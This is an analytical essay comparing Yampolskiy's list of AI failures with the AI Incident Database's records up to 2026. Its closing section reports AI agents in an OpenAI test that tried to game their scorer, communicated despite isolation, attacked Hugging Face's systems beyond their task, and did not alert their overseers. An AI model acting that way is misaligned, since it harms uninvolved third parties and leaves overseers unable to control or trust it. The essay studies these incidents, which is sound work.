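Some incidents in the AI Incident Database still reflect Yampolskiy's references. *Incident 38* includes the same Kotaku UK article on *Elite: Dangerous* that he cited in 2016. *Incident 1* is dated 19 May 2015, the date of the Wall Street Journal article he cited for YouTube Kids, although that article is not among the incident's 14 reports. The 1984 medical matching program is on the journal version of his list but not in the 2016 timeline. Someone searching recent news would be unlikely to find it, so Yoon probably worked from the longer journal version.

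The harm rule would remove much of what most interested Yampolskiy. The simulated creatures fail Yoon's test on two counts, because they are academic and harmless. A developer who wants to know how a learning system can go wrong may learn more from them than from another report of a car crash, but the database was meant to answer McGregor's question, "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system?"

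The rule also let in some doubtful cases. The AIID names "video game players" as the harmed party in Incident 38, but they lost only virtual spaceships. Its entry for Incident 42 describes the economist Alvin Roth explaining the matching program and suggesting changes to its algorithm, which sounds more like an academic paper than an event. The false nuclear alarm of 1983 fits the AIID's definition as a case of near harm, but a strict reading of Yoon's rule would exclude it.

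### What a database adds to a list

In the 2016 timeline, the YouTube Kids case is one sentence with one link. Incident 1 in the AIID has reports from 2015 to 2018, starting with a parents' petition and including YouTube's account of what it was doing about the problem. The reports show that the trouble continued for years after the first complaints.

Collecting several reports also preserves disagreement. McGregor's example is Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which had 18 reports in 2020. People disputed how much the technology was to blame and how much human error was, and anyone summarizing the crashes in a single line would have had to take a side. Incidents have titles now, but they were originally identified only by number, because McGregor expected descriptions to change as people learned more and doubted that companies and campaigners would agree on wording.

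McGregor also proposed using the number of reports as a rough measure of interest in an incident. The *Elite: Dangerous* case shows a problem with this, because three of its 11 reports are general articles on AI failures or risks. One of the three is TechRepublic's top ten, which drew partly on Yampolskiy's timeline, so the timeline helped produce some of the coverage that makes the incident look well reported.

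A company about to launch a translation feature could search the database for relevant incidents it hadn't heard of. In 2020, a search for "translate" returned 40 reports, including the case of a man arrested after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". McGregor also wanted researchers to be able to follow trends, such as the rate of incidents involving policing, though the database can give them only counts of such incidents, not rates.

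Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. A few people do most of the work. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, has submitted 902 new incidents, far more than any other named contributor.

The database has no official taxonomy. McGregor gives a political reason for this in the 2020 version. Members of the Partnership on AI had considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in computer vision, but they could not even agree on whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people. An official taxonomy of AI harm would have led to the same kind of disagreement. Outside groups therefore write their own taxonomies and apply them to the shared set of incidents, and users can filter by whichever they prefer.

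The results don't always agree, which a one-line list would not have shown. For *Elite: Dangerous*, CSET's early taxonomy lists the problem as "specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what its designers wanted. An MIT taxonomy, applied by a machine, lists it as "lack of capability or robustness". Yampolskiy would probably side with CSET, since the game's AI was, if anything, too capable. A later CSET taxonomy dates the incident to 26 May 2016, a week before the date at the top of the same page.

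### What the editors found difficult

After several years of this work, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues published *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which describes the cases they found hardest. It reviews more than 750 incidents and the two most prominent taxonomies, CSET's and the one by Pittaras and McGregor, which records a system's goals, methods and failures.

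Many incidents have no clear date. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued after the accusations, as many children went into foster care. Editors could record one incident or a separate one for each family, and their choice would greatly change a chart of incidents per year.

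Repeated failures raise much the same problem as Yampolskiy's rule about first occurrences. If a popular chatbot invents facts in a small share of its answers, it may mislead thousands of people in nearly the same way. The AIID's editors devised the category of "variant" for cases that involve the same system as a known incident, have the same causes and do similar harm. They file each variant under the original incident. This keeps a record of the repeats, but someone still has to decide whether two cases have the same causes, and news reports of crashes involving driver-assistance software often lack the technical detail needed to decide.

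Some harms are spread so thinly that individual victims are hard to identify. In one incident, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Perhaps no single viewer was harmed, but Paeth and colleagues think the effect on society may be serious. They include such cases, though they concede that these are among the hardest to analyse.

The biggest difficulty is missing information, because the editors rely on public sources, which rarely describe how a system worked inside. Even the company that built the system may have kept no useful records. Saying that an AI caused a harm implies that the harm would not have happened without it, and often nobody can establish that. Paeth and colleagues conclude that compulsory reporting would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy deals with the problem by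 labeling each technical cause as known or potential and keeping the text that supports it. Yampolskiy's entries have no such labels, so a newspaper's guess looks as certain as a well-documented research result.

Classification is also slow. By 2024, annotators had applied each of the two main taxonomies to fewer than a third of the incidents. CSET found that refining its definitions and examples could reduce disagreement between annotators but not eliminate it, partly because they brought different personal and cultural experiences to the work.

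Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy is also limited because it is designed to identify technical causes, which some incidents don't have. For example, software may work perfectly when someone uses it to make a deepfake (a convincing fake image or recording) to mislead voters. This still counts as an incident in the AIID, though Yampolskiy's rules would exclude it.

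## What the record since 2019 shows about the forecasts

Yampolskiy forecast that AI failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the obvious record to compare with this forecast, although part of it began as his own list. The overlap has little effect on the comparison, because his cases are old. They raise the early counts and so make later growth look slightly smaller than it was.

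### More incidents

Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The database's total has also grown quickly. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) had 874 incidents available for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded 962 on 10 March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights*.

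Atherton, the lead editor of the AI Incident Database, posts a summary of new incidents every three months. The figures below come from three of these summaries, the *AI Incident Roundup* from 2025, the next one (2026) and the one from August 2026. The row for February to April fills the gap between two summaries, and the last row runs to the newest entry on the database's front page in mid-November. Incident numbers are identifiers, so they are a better guide to the pace of additions than to the exact total.

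| Period | Incident numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. According to Stanford HAI, it found 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly total up to then. In November 2026, it held about 18,935 incidents and "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The software collects very broadly, and its entries included a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts. The monitor and the AIID both show a sharp rise, but they probably draw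 on many of the same news stories, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

Counts of misbehaving AI agents vary even more with the method. Atherton classed 11 of the incidents from May to July 2026 under agents and cybersecurity. A British observatory that tracks only loss of control over AI logged 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios story about incidents inside AI companies, most of which had no known effect on the outside world. Depending on the source chosen, someone could argue that failures were rising rapidly or that they were rare.

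### Why the counts do not give a rate

A case normally enters the AIID only if a journalist writes about it, someone submits the story and an editor accepts it. A change at any of these steps can change the count even if AI behaves the same way. Atherton told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The count also depends on how active a few frequent submitters are.

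The editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. In mid-2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents in that batch concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

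Delay in recording incidents has the opposite effect. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland dated June 2021, which was given its incident number almost five years later. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of the time between each incident and its first published report, and editors may take longer still to add the incident. The counts for recent years are therefore the least complete, and the 2025 count of 362 will probably grow.

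*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that laws are beginning to require incident reporting. But the European and Californian rules cover only the most serious incidents, as Booth explains, so they will not produce a count of all AI incidents.

The largest gap is still the lack of data on how much people use AI. The AIID's yearly count of incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but if AI use grew by more than that, recorded incidents per use fell.

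*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, tries to make this correction by comparing an index of incidents with AI use, drawing on the AIID, company disclosures, complaints under European law and court filings. It reports a decline in the ratio, and its discussion of errors makes sense only if this means fewer incidents per unit of use. The result is fragile because, as the proposal warns, newspapers may cover fewer individual incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio even if AI were no safer. The OECD's remark that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news is weaker evidence, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of AI use.

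What Yampolskiy forecast also differs from what the AIID counts. In Atherton's grouping of the 148 incidents, 27 are scams and impersonation, 25 are political influence operations and 12 involve sexual imagery. In most of these 64, people used AI to do something harmful and the AI did it competently. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious users have grown the most, rising eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Much of the growth is therefore in cases that Yampolskiy's definition of failure excludes.

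Recorded AI failures have become more frequent, as Yampolskiy forecast, but the figures do not show that a given system doing a given task fails more often than its counterpart did in 2019.

### Worse incidents

It is harder to tell whether incidents have become more serious, partly because "more serious" could refer to the worst case, the average case or the total harm. The worst case tends to get worse as the number of incidents grows, even if nothing else changes. If each incident independently had a 1 in 200 chance of being a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 39% in a year with 100 incidents and about 84% in a year with 362. Evidence that capability makes failures more serious would have to show that the share of grave incidents had risen, or that the same kind of failure now did more damage.

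The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* is the main attempt to grade severity across the AIID. It uses a language model to rate the harm described in reports on each of 1,600 incidents, on a scale adapted from CSET's taxonomy. The team has spot-checked the ratings but has not yet validated them systematically, and it advises users to treat trends as indicative.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) builds on these ratings. It covers ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to damage to democracy, and rates each separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Each incident therefore has 30 ratings, so the study's 44,940 ratings cover 1,498 incidents. Its method generalises the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is spread. It therefore measures how concentrated the harm is, not whether incidents are getting worse over time.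 The ratings are also ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and a zero means only that the rater recorded no harm of that kind. An incident whose news coverage never mentions money could get the same financial score as one that cost nothing.

Deaths are easier to recognise than degrees of harm, but their cause is often in dispute. At least seven of the 148 incidents from May to July 2026 concern killings, suicides or a fatal crash. Several are allegations that a chatbot helped someone plan violence or failed to prevent a suicide. In another case, a driver reportedly said that a Tesla's driver assistance was on when the car hit a house. Another is a US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played some part. Two of the sixteen entries in the 2016 timeline involved a death. That is a higher share, but the difference reflects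 how people chose the entries rather than how dangerous AI was.

Trends in severity are still harder to judge because the press chooses which incidents to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that such records favour sudden, alarming events that reach court. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. If journalists also stop covering minor mishaps as AI becomes familiar, the average recorded incident will become more severe even if the average actual incident does not.

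The forecast about seriousness is therefore unproven on the aggregate data. The best evidence for it comes from comparing individual cases.

### Three of the specific predictions

Yampolskiy predicted in 2016 that hiring software would be systematically biased and would therefore pick poor performers. In October 2018 the press reported that Amazon had built a hiring tool and found it biased against women. According to the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page, Amazon reportedly developed the tool between 2014 and 2017 and trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The database dates the incident to August 2016, two months before Yampolskiy posted his prediction.

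Yampolskiy had therefore unknowingly described something that was probably already happening. His prediction was still a success, and a somewhat informative one, since hiring software could have failed in other ways. But it was not difficult to make, because the biased admissions software of 1988 had failed in much the same way. Half of the prediction also remains open, because the Amazon reports describe whom the tool marked down but do not establish that the people it preferred did their jobs badly. By the time Yampolskiy's journal paper went online on 27 November 2018, the Amazon story was more than a month old.

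The prediction that AI doctors would make some misdiagnoses that a human would not was almost certain to come true, because one example is enough. A pneumonia model came close in 2015 when it rated asthma patients as low risk, an error of prognosis that few doctors would make. Newer systems also have odd weaknesses. Stanford HAI describes a test of whether 24 language models can tell what is true from what someone believes. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on true beliefs but 64.4% when a user stated a false belief in the first person. Patients with mistaken ideas about their illness may state such beliefs, though the test did not involve real diagnoses and GPT-4o is now an old model. The prediction does not address whether AI or doctors make more serious errors overall, which is more useful to know when choosing between them.

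The most specific prediction was that a robot explorer on Mars would misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater. In January 2024 NASA's helicopter Ingenuity, which had to fly itself because of the radio delay from Earth, landed hard and broke its rotor blades. NASA's investigators concluded that its navigation system had probably misjudged its motion. The system tracked features on the ground, and the smooth sand below had too few of them. Yampolskiy correctly predicted the kind of mistake, though Ingenuity did not fall into a crater. His word "eventually" was too vague to help an engineer judge when a failure would happen. NASA had planned up to five flights, and the accident came at the end of the 72nd.

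The hiring and Mars predictions were the informative ones because each included a mechanism. The five predictions not checked here were almost certain to come true.

### What the list left out

Some later incidents closely repeat old entries. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler, nine years after Tay did much the same. Stanford HAI reports that the posts followed an update that loosened Grok's safety filters. Under the rule about first occurrences, Grok would not get an entry, although a repeat is more worrying in one respect, because the industry already knew about the problem.

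Other kinds of incident have no real precedent on the list. Atherton's batch contains 19 cases of errors in formal documents, many of them court filings that cite nonexistent judgments. Yampolskiy's rule covers these, since software for legal research failed at legal research, but nothing on the list suggests that lawyers would file the results unchecked. The batch also has 11 cases in which chatbots allegedly encouraged delusions, self-harm or violence. These chatbots may cause harm by doing too well what people like about them, being agreeable and always available.

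Deepfakes are the largest omission. Booth reports that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Yampolskiy excluded intentional harm, which made his concept of failure clearer but made his history a worse guide to the harm that AI would do.

### The Hugging Face break-in

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of the July 2026 break-in, which OpenAI agents carried out during a cybersecurity test. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much material, they had to delegate much of the analysis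 to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

In the test, each agent had to exploit a known flaw in software, but some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared system for installing software, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the main aim was to learn how the scoring worked.

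The agents had found a way to produce the required answers within hours. They did not rely on it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, did not exist.

This is the same kind of reward hacking as in two cases on the 2019 list, Eurisko and the toppling creatures of 1994. But the creatures could exploit only the physics of their simulation, whereas the agents of 2026 could divide up work, run experiments for one another and reach computers belonging to people uninvolved in the test.

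The creatures also had no description of what their designers wanted. The agents, by contrast, often wrote in their reasoning that attacking real companies was outside their task, but most carried on, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

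Yampolskiy's rule about eventual failure describes this case poorly. The agents' failure at their impossible tasks hurt nobody; they did harm by competently pursuing an aim nobody had wanted them to have. The case still supports Yampolskiy's broader claim better than the incident counts do, because a familiar kind of mistake did more damage in a more capable system.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better engineering would have prevented it. The agents communicated through software not designed to keep its users apart, and some of the tasks were broken. These are ordinary faults that ordinary engineering can fix. But agents this capable will find such faults faster than earlier systems did, so developers have less room for carelessness.

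### Accidents as warnings

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If accidents do alert people to the dangers of AI, someone might be tempted to stage a small one. Yampolskiy argues against this in a later paper, "Against Purposeful Artificial Intelligence Failures", using inoculation theory. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the 1960s to explain why people who have heard a weak argument against their beliefs become better at resisting a strong one. A staged accident could act like the weak argument. People would see that AI had gone wrong but done limited damage, and they might then take later warnings less seriously.

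The argument is a problem for Yampolskiy's own list. If mild accidents inoculate people, a long catalogue of them might too. Nearly everything on the list had limited effects, and humanity survived all of it, so a reader could easily conclude that AI failures are frequent and tolerable.

Recent events give some support to the opposing view, that smaller incidents can change opinion and policy. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June 2026, the prime minister announced an AI safety regulator with powers to require rapid incident reports, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD monitor. Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale around the start of that year. Booth reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it, the British government promised a new law, and xAI restricted the feature.

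These reactions were quick but narrow. A ban on sexualised images does not address agents that attack other companies, and a regulator for present systems may or may not be able to control a superintelligence. Most incidents get much less attention. Of the 962 that Richards and colleagues examined, only 48 had a response tagged in the database, though the editors only began tagging responses in 2023. The problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed also continued. In late October 2026, agents in another company's safety tests tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI, and the attempt was recorded as Incident 1828.

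Neither side has the evidence to settle the matter. That would require comparing people's views before and after an accident, then measuring their response to a later warning. But there is a case against staging an accident whether or not inoculation occurs. A staged accident could hurt people or spread further than its organisers intended, and if the public found out, it would have good reason to distrust the next genuine warning. Real incidents already happen every month, so a fake one also seems unlikely to add much.
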